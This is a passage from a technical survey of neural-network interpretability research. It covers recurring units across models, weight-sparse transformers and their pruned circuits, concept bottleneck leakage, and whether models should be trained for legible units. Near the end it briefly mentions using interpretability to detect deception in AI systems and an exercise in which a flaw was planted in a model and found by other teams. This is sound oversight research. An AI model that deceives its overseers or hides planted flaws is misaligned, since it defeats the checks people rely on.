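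Chance is an unlikely explanation for the matches, although models with more units have more opportunities for accidental ones. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend with size. The trend also vanished when the researchers scrambled which inputs went with which activations. The power law held when they counted only units that recurred in three model families. However, none of these controls involved rotating the activations.

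The matching rule may undercount the units that the models have in common. If a large model has several near-copies of a unit, some of them may have no mutual partner. The falling share could therefore partly reflect more duplication, as well as more units found in only one model.

#### Rising selectivity

Dravid and colleagues found that recurring units became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. They call this separation the "Neuron Polarization Effect". More of the recurring units also specialised in areas such as code and mathematics. A model trained further on code selected using their JavaScript unit performed as well as one trained on code selected with the correct labels.

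This pattern may help explain why studies of monosemanticity and model size disagree. Yan and colleagues found no consistent trend in average monosemanticity across Pythia models. If a small group of units becomes more selective while a faster-growing group does not, the average could rise or fall. The studies also use different measures, so this can be only part of the explanation.

#### A model based on capacity

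To explain these results, Dravid and colleagues extend the idea that features compete for limited dimensions. Their model assumes that a network always represents more features than it has units. It ranks the features by how much they reduce the loss, and importance falls quickly with rank *r*, in proportion to *r*^−*β*, with *β* greater than 1.

Each feature has an isolation score *s*, based on the unit most closely aligned with it. The score is the variance in that unit's activation that comes from the feature, divided by the variance that comes from all other features. If the feature accounts for 80% of the variance, *s* is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A feature produces a recurring unit only if *s* exceeds a threshold greater than 1, so the feature must account for more than half of the unit's variance.

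Suppose two networks each have a unit for the same feature with the same *s*, but the other features mixed into the two units are unrelated. The correlation between the units is then

*s* / (*s* + 1)

The correlation is 0.8 when *s* = 4 but only 0.2 when *s* = 0.25, and in the second case some other unit may well be a better match. Clean units therefore tend to recur, unlike mixed ones. As networks grow, more features become isolated enough to recur, but the number of features stored in mixtures grows faster, so the share of units that recur falls and the gap in selectivity widens.

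The explanation assumes that each network mixes features differently. Lecomte's experiments make this plausible, because random starting weights determined which features shared a unit. But the data could also make some mixtures more likely, such as those of features that almost never occur together. Separately trained networks might then develop the same polysemantic units, and finding the same unit in several networks would be a less reliable sign that it has a single meaning.

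### A theorem about hard tasks

*Contravariance Theory* argues that a task can force networks to share axes. The name refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that succeed at them should resemble each other. The main theorems cover networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

A ReLU unit's output bends at a point that later weighted sums cannot move. For example, ReLU(*x* − 1) is flat until *x* = 1 and then rises, while ReLU(*x* − 2) is flat until *x* = 2. Multiplying either output by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the bend at the same *x*. In a layer with many inputs, a unit's output bends where its weighted sum is zero, so the bend is tied to that unit's axis.

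This is why two networks that agree, up to a linear transformation, in successive layers must share the axes that the task requires, apart from their order and scale. If the task needs the bends of at least *m* of a layer's *d* units, then

share of matched axes ≥ *m*/*d*

For example, if a task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, two networks that meet these conditions must share at least 60% of their axes. If the networks' activations match only approximately, this minimum falls by an amount that depends on how much they differ.

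A further theorem drops the assumption that the networks already agree in neighbouring layers. If two networks agree at their last layer, they must also agree one layer earlier, and the argument repeats back through the network. *Contravariance Theory* calls this process "zippering". It requires minimal networks, in which no unit is redundant. Even then, it can fail for a vanishingly small fraction of possible weight settings.

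#### Whether real networks meet the conditions

It is unclear how close trained networks come to being minimal. *Contravariance Theory* leaves this open, but argues that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. It cites as evidence that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that they use their extra capacity.

The ablation results for the sentiment unit and for networks that generalise well suggest redundancy. However, ablation does not measure *m*, because a network might use a unit that a retrained version could do without. A better way to estimate *m* would be to retrain networks with progressively narrower layers and find the width at which performance drops.

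Training could also be biased towards the exceptional weights. The proof that they are rare treats all weights as equally likely, but an optimizer reaches only certain regions of weight space. *Contravariance Theory* finds no reason to expect such a bias but does not rule it out.

Thobani and colleagues (2025), whose results *Contravariance Theory* discusses, trained networks similar to AlexNet from different random seeds. The networks' activations agreed closely up to a linear transformation before each activation function and much less after it, but agreement rose again in the next layer. *Contravariance Theory* takes this as a sign that the networks keep useful information on shared axes, while other activity varies between networks and later layers filter it out. If so, the networks contain activity that the task does not need, and they are probably not minimal.

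The theorem is also compatible with Dravid and colleagues' finding that the share of recurring units falls as models grow. Larger models reach a lower loss, which may require more units, but if *m* grows more slowly than *d*, the guaranteed share *m*/*d* shrinks. This is only a consistency check, because the theorem sets a minimum and nobody has measured *m* in these models.

For transformers, the theory predicts shared axes in MLP layers and matching components within attention layers, but not in the residual stream. This is consistent with the negative results for vision transformers. The theory does not predict the small preference that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual streams of language models, which needs another cause, such as the Adam optimizer or input from a few MLP units.

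### Shared axes and localist codes

Two networks can share every axis while using a dense distributed code rather than a localist one. Suppose both represent eight animals with three on/off units, and each animal has its own pattern, from 000 to 111, which is the same in both networks. Their units match perfectly, and most rotations would make the match worse. But each unit is active for four animals, so no single unit identifies any of them.

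A localist code can also fail the test. If two networks have room for dedicated units for only some of the words they have learned, those words might differ between the networks. Each network would have units that stand for single items, but few of those units would have a match in the other network.

Shared axes count against Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that individual units are no more meaningful than random directions. In convolutional networks, rotating one network's axes clearly affects how well its units match those of another network, which should not happen if that conclusion were right.

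The brain results support localists less than they might appear to. An fMRI voxel combines the activity of a vast number of neurons, so agreement between people's voxels shows that neurons with similar preferences cluster together in similar ways, but not what any one neuron responds to. Single-cell recordings, such as those of the Jennifer Aniston neuron, address that question more directly.

The recurring units that Dravid and colleagues found are the best evidence for localists, because they become more selective as models grow. But they also make up a shrinking share of all units, and a unit for JavaScript or mathematics responds to a broad subject rather than a single word or object.

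## Methods that train for legible internals

The recurring units that Dravid and colleagues found arose in ordinary training, but developers can also design training to make units easier to interpret. Some methods limit a network's connections or activity without specifying what each unit should represent, while others assign each unit a concept in advance.

### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. The team, at OpenAI, trained them to predict Python code. Each training step has two parts:

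1. A variant of Adam updates every weight, as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero and resets the rest to zero.

All the weights can be nonzero at first, but the fraction allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The model also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer, which is a milder constraint than the one on weights.

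A model with few connections should be less likely to spread a concept over many units. Suppose one neuron detects a concept and five later neurons use it. If the concept occupies a single channel (one coordinate of the residual stream), the model needs one weight to write it and five to read it. Spreading it over four channels would take four weights to write and 20 to read. A dense model has all these weights anyway, but in a weight-sparse model the extra weights leave fewer for everything else.

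A weight-sparse model has few connections, and mixing several concepts on one channel uses more of them, because a neuron that needs only one concept must cancel out the others. Mixing is also less necessary, since the model can have more channels without having more nonzero weights.

Weight sparsity also makes the axes of the residual stream special, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

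The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts weight sparsity, which constrains the whole network, with SoLU, which constrains only the activations in MLP layers.

### Pruning a model to a circuit

A circuit is a set of units and connections that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues looked for circuits for 20 simple Python tasks, each of which is a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string.

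Each node in the model was given a switch so that an optimizer could search for the smallest circuit that performs a task. A node is an MLP neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The optimizer adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes still on. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

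On average, the weight-sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the models depended on those nodes.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers measured size. They mainly counted edges, but they pruned nodes rather than individual weights. Between ten neurons and ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges, even if most of those weights are negligible, while a sparse model has far fewer.

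Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser without changing its width shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions. They point out that the wider model can represent more functions and has fewer connections per neuron. However, they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

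### A circuit that closes quotations

In Python, a string can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

Two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One acts as a quote detector and is positive for either kind of mark. The other acts as a quote-type classifier and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

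A later attention head carries the type to the end of the string. An attention head gives each token a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value, while the query is always positive.

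Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 5, and nine other tokens have keys of 0. The opening mark then receives a weight of

*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 9) ≈ 0.94

If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head outputs either +0.94, which favours a double closing mark, or −0.94, which favours a single one.

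The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which belong to this circuit. The same parts may therefore contribute to other computations too. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes respond to across all the training data, not just this task, and found that some but not all have exactly one meaning. One channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they chose it as an especially clear example.

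### A circuit that counts brackets

In another task, the model must close a list with "]" if it is flat or "]]" if it is nested. The researchers describe three steps:

1. The encoding of an opening bracket activates channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth.
3. A second head responds only if that value is above a threshold, which makes the model output "]]".

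An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should make predictable mistakes. This simplified example assumes that the second head responds above 0.08:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] |
| Nested | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat, after a comment with an extra bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] (wrong) |

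Gao and colleagues confirmed that both predicted kinds of mistake occur. The unpruned model closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. These results support the explanation more strongly than a small circuit alone would, because the explanation predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find it.

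The explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in their description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. The depth channel also shows that a unit with one meaning may need more than an on/off description, since its strength differs for tokens outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

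### When pruned circuits mislead

Drori (2026) repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so differences in the number of weights cannot explain the smaller circuits. These circuits may still be unfaithful, because pruning can produce a circuit that solves a task differently from the original model.

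The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not match the models' own computation:

- **Nonsense tasks:** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". It was over 95% accurate, although the original model had no reason to have learned this rule. A comparable circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.
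- **Missing attention:** In the original model, an attention head focused on the person's name. In the pruned model, the same head gave every token equal weight, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were nearly silent for other words.
- **Changed meanings:** One node was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original.

Pruning could also keep the wrong rule. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. A model can predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so both rules gave the right answer.

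The original model was correct on 81% of sentences in which the genders matched, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many pruned circuits assigned almost no probability to the correct pronoun on these sentences. Of 100 attempts with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, and the resulting circuits behaved very differently from one another on the new sentences.

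Pruning can mislead because switching off most of a network changes the signals that reach the remaining nodes. A search over thousands of switches may find a combination that produces the right answers even if the original network produces them differently. Drori cites earlier work in which similar methods found successful circuits for vision tasks in networks with random weights.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether weight-sparse training is useful. Drori also set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages might give more faithful ones. The experiments therefore show that small size and accuracy are not enough evidence that a circuit is faithful, but not that the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong. The complete model's bracket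 errors support at least their explanation of the bracket circuit.

### Explaining individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task in advance. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of trained models and asked when each one matters:

1. They set the weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most.
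2. They gave these passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters.
3. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not.

If a rule is good, restoring a removed weight only where the rule applies should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should recover very little. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 90%, while restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, a recovery of 10%.

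The score is the lower of the first recovery and 1 minus the second, so this rule scores 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the tokens. Without the limit on tokens, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score. One successful rule described a weight that mattered only when the current token was "import" or "from".

The researchers then rescored each rule on ten new samples of text and counted the weights that reliably passed:

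| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The closest comparison is between Drori's two models, because Drori trained both on the same stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's work as coupling a sparse core to a dense output head, but Drori's post describes complete sparse models trained alongside a separate dense one.

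Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's abstract gives higher figures for sparse models, 12% to 31%, but these still leave most nonzero weights unexplained. The paper's claim that the great majority of parameters have explanations depends on including the weights that are zero. Weights with large effects did better, and about a quarter of them passed the strictest test.

These results fit the view of Leo Gao, who led the original team. In his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. The clear quotation-mark circuit is therefore unrepresentative of the rest of its network.

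A better way of writing rules could raise the rate. Most of the rules checked only the current token or its immediate neighbours, and none tracked anything like whether the text was inside a string. A weight that did so would probably fail even if a person could easily describe its role.

A unit's weights can also reveal distinctions that its label hides. One neuron in the Python model appeared to detect numbers. It had nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, and several of these rules separated one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

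### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Explaining a weight-sparse model does not directly explain the dense models that people use. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train special models a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. Training rewards both accurate conversion and good predictions from hybrids in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest.

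In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was smaller.

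This is evidence that the bridge can find a direction for the concept in the dense model, but it does not show that the dense model uses the same circuit. Both tests involved four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's weights instead of training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix *W* as the product of two sparse matrices:

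*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* define a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights. Compared with other replacements of equal accuracy, the researchers' replacements needed less than 1% of the data and gave circuits with fewer connections. But the new units belong to the approximation, so the method describes the dense model sparsely without making that model's own units more selective.

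### Limiting active units in wide layers

If layers are wide enough, sparse activity may work better than earlier attempts suggested. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 units but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

The test covered 100 randomly chosen units. GPT-4o-mini described each unit from its strongest activations, then used the description to decide whether the unit was active in each of 20 new examples. The unit was active in half of them, so guessing would score 0.5.

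| Model | Units per MLP layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, with equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, with equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active units | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The two models with 8,192 units had the same design and training data, so the comparison is good evidence that the limit on activity made the units easier to describe. It does not show that each unit has one meaning. Suppose a unit has two equally common meanings and its description names only one. That description would correctly classify the ten inactive examples and half of the active ones, for a score of 0.75, and a description that named both meanings could score 1.

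The result appears to conflict with that of Bricken and colleagues, whose units stayed polysemantic under extreme sparsity. One possible reason is width, since a model with many spare units has less need to combine contexts in one unit. The stories' simplicity may also have helped. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense unit combined about 150 of the sparse units.

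Using fewer active units raised the loss, but wider layers could compensate. Going from 64 active units to eight required layers about 2.3 times as wide for the same loss. The researchers also looked for circuits that gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. They found one for 14 of 15 prompts, with a median size of 12 neurons. But they set all other neurons to zero, so Drori's concerns may apply to these circuits too.

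*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) lets each of 768 experts write to only one coordinate of the residual stream, whereas in a standard mixture-of-experts layer every chosen expert can write to all of them. A router chooses 38 experts for each token.

A language model described each coordinate from passages where it was strongly active. The researchers measured how much better the description fitted new examples from that coordinate than descriptions of other coordinates did:

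| Model | Specificity of coordinates | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| One coordinate per expert | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The new design predicted slightly better than the dense model with almost the same computation per token, but it had more than twice as many weights. The standard mixture of experts predicted much better with about 3% more computation. Restricting where experts can write therefore seems to have made the coordinates clearer but prediction worse.

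The specificity score again relies on strong activations, but Mankash and colleagues also tested the coordinates by changing them. They took the values of seven coordinates from a prompt about right angles and added them to those for the prompt "A rectangle has four", which changed the model's next word from "sides" to "degrees".

### Assigning concepts to units

All these methods leave people to work out what the units mean. A concept bottleneck model instead assigns each unit a named concept before training. Koh and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it, an encoder *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept values, and a predictor *f* uses only these values to choose the label:

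*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

A bird classifier might have one unit for red wings and another for a hooked beak. If the network misses the red wings in a photograph, a person can correct that unit's value and see whether the predicted species changes.

Developers can train the two parts separately or together. Either way, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the standard method needs a label for every concept in each training example, as well as the final answer. With 10,000 photographs and 100 concepts, that is a million concept labels. A related limit, noted by Barez and colleagues, is that methods that search trained networks for labelled concepts cannot discover features nobody has thought of.

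The list of concepts can also leave out information that the task needs. If two bird species differ only in leg colour and the list has no concept for legs, a bottleneck that passes on only the listed concepts cannot tell them apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, aligns the axes of a hidden layer with concepts without requiring every prediction to pass through a complete list. It transforms the layer's activation vector *z* in two steps:

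output = *Q*ᵀ*W*(*z* − *μ*)

Subtracting the mean *μ* and multiplying by *W* makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with equal variance. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the rotation *Q* can be trained to maximize how strongly example images of each concept activate that concept's axis. Developers need example images of each concept but do not have to label every concept in every training image.

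This method chooses a rotation of the layer that makes its units meaningful. But uncorrelated units can still share information. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, although *x* completely determines *x*². An axis named after a concept can therefore carry information about other things.

### Hidden information in named units

The same problem, called leakage, occurs in concept bottlenecks. A unit may predict its assigned concept accurately and also carry information that the concept's label does not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people as male or female. The network's unit for "young" is polysemantic because it also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict the answer.

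In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, true on/off labels for these concepts identify the answer for 20% of images and leave a guess for the rest. The best possible accuracy is therefore 60%:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

A network usually gives each concept a probability instead of an on/off value. It might give "is a 3" a probability of 0.08 for an image of a 5 and 0.01 for an image of a 6. Neither image shows a 3, but the second part of the network can use the small difference to identify the 5 as an odd number. Weak activations caused a similar problem in SoLU models.

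*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the answer *y* in the probabilities *ĉ* once the on/off concepts *c* are known:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty. In the digit example, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty for 80% of images, or an average of 0.8 bits across all images. If the probabilities revealed the answer every time, leakage would be 0.8 bits.

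Accuracy alone cannot reveal leakage, because leakage often improves it. A simple test is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer match the images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A model that relies only on the meaning of its concepts should then score 10%, and a higher score indicates leakage.

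A "label-free" model, which saves labelling work by getting its concept values from another model instead of from human labels, leaked strongly. Its final layer could get class information from the exact strengths of the concept units, so in this comparison its unit names were less reliable than those of the new model proposed in the paper. The new model, which represents how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage when it had complete concept labels.

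Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that units carry information unrelated to their concepts because standard training rewards them for predicting those concepts but does not penalise them for carrying anything else. They add a penalty on this unrelated information. This should make the units' concept names more accurate, but a classifier can no longer use the extra information to make up for missing concepts.

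Some designs add a separate path for information that the named concepts don't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such paths as another source of leakage, because they let the network reach its answer without using the named concepts. A developer can train the network to keep concept information out of the extra path, but correcting a named unit may still have little effect if the answer depends mainly on that path.

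### Named concepts in language models

Researchers have recently extended concept bottlenecks from classifiers to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 version for protein sequences and introduces Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts. Its developers aim to reach millions of concepts.

A list of 100,000 concepts leaves out less than a shorter one, but people could not label a million passages for all of them by hand. That would require 100 billion judgements, so developers would need software to supply most of the labels. Errors in those labels could then give units the wrong names, even without leakage.

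Such designs remain unusual. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers mostly discover concepts in large language models after training. With weight-sparse training, researchers still have to find the concepts afterward. A concept bottleneck names its units at the start, but researchers must test separately whether those units carry only what their names suggest.

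## Whether developers should train for legible units

Developers can build models whose units people can read, or they can train ordinary models and try to interpret them afterwards. The argument for building in legibility depends on four claims:

1. Reading ordinary models after training is inadequate.
2. Training can make units legible at a bearable cost.
3. The units stay legible as models grow.
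4. Legible units give people the understanding they need to oversee AI systems, for example to detect deception.

A weaker version of the argument might not need all four. For instance, small legible models might still be useful for research even if legibility disappears in large models.

### Reading ordinary models after training

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei describes how Anthropic, the AI company he runs, tries to interpret ordinary models. Its researchers found some neurons with clear meanings in language models, but most were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". They then used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models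 by 2027.

Researchers who moved to autoencoders assumed that individual neurons are a poor starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to estimate how much each neuron affected the choice. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, fixed the rest at their average activations and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

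They judged circuits by two scores. If *m* is the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb, then:

Faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit active − *m* with no neurons active) / (*m* for the full model − *m* with no neurons active)

Here "active" means free to vary with the input. Completeness uses the same formula, but its first term is *m* with every neuron active except those in the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 with no neurons active, 4.8 with only the circuit active, and 1.2 with everything except the circuit active. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95, and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

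Circuits of about 200 neurons, at most 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, were nearly perfect on both scores. They were about as small and faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries. The count leaves out the attention layers, which also help connect a verb with its subject.

Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the output of each MLP layer, where another set of weights has already mixed the neurons together and no activation function gives the coordinates a special role. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

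A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value for one sentence to its value for the other, and averages the gradient over the steps. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the model as linear around a given sentence by freezing parts such as the attention weights. It then estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by a single gradient. Where the model multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*, this calculation would count the product twice, as *ab* + *ba*, so RelP halves it. The team used these approximations only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

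The results also held when the researchers chose neurons without using paired sentences. The evidence was slightly weaker in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons were competitive with autoencoder entries but did not clearly match them.

In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the team found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

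### Why small circuits can contain mixed units

A small circuit shows that a few neurons account for most of the MLP layers' contribution to one task, but not what those neurons do on other text. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects in English and to certain verbs in Portuguese. If the test sentences contain no Portuguese, the neuron will respond only to plural subjects, so the search will rank it as highly as a neuron that never responds to anything else.

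The verb-agreement circuit contains a neuron much like this. It activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Another activates positively at the end of pairs of names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negatively on plural words in other languages. Treating positive and negative activations as separate units would separate the meanings in these two cases, but not in cases where unrelated meanings share a sign. For example, one neuron's automatic description lists both "Study" and "Who" for its negative activations.

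The automatic descriptions are also unreliable. When Arora and colleagues examined one neuron themselves, they found that its positive activations marked plural nouns in several languages, but its description mentioned words for qualities or categories. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections add to the difficulty, since the team started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

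Their results therefore weaken one reason for training special models, the belief that circuits made of ordinary models' neurons cannot be small, but they do not show that those neurons are easy to interpret.

### Faults of sparse autoencoders

Matching sparse autoencoders is also a modest standard, because they have several known faults. For example, they reconstruct a layer's activations imperfectly, and the part they miss has no interpretation but can still affect the model's output. In the verb-agreement tests, the autoencoder circuits could include this missing part as if it were another feature.

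Autoencoders can also split one feature into several entries, or absorb a general feature into a more specific one. For example, an entry for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "snake" because a separate entry for "snake" covers it. Someone who relied on the general entry would miss that word. Barez and colleagues also list entries that never activate, duplicate entries, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed.

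It is also unclear whether the features belong to the model. They might instead reflect the training data or the autoencoder's design, as Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. The paper cites evidence that different kinds of autoencoder can score similarly when researchers use the autoencoders' entries to detect concepts, but behave differently when researchers change them.

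Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that there are no lie detectors he trusts. He also regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports on new models as experimental, and does not think its conclusions depend on it. But Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some using interpretability tools. Reading ordinary models is therefore useful but not yet dependable. This supports the first claim, but does not show that models trained for legibility would be easier to oversee.

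### The cost of legible training

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run, and much of this difference comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these models are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible circuits manage about 60 trillion. Each useful operation therefore takes about 16 times as long on the flexible circuits, not counting the time needed to fetch scattered weights.

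Training is also wasteful because it calculates a gradient for every weight and then sets nearly all the weights to zero, and many neurons stop responding to any input. Better software and training methods could reduce this waste, but the researchers believe some disadvantage is unavoidable, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space for wiring that could connect any weight to any part of the calculation.

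The ParityTransformer, developed by Mack and colleagues, is much cheaper to train than a weight-sparse model. They estimate that a version with 1.3 billion weights costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an equally capable dense model, compared with 100 to 1,000 times for a weight-sparse model at the ratios that Gao and colleagues give.

Before each MLP layer, the ParityTransformer rewrites the residual stream as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list. Storing and fetching a learned list that long would be slow, so the model calculates each direction from its position in the list, written in binary. Most directions have coordinates of equal size, and the sign of each coordinate depends on whether the binary digits chosen for that coordinate contain an even or odd number of 1s. For example, direction 6 is 110 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive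 because both are 1s, and a coordinate that uses the first and last digits is negative because only one of them is a 1.

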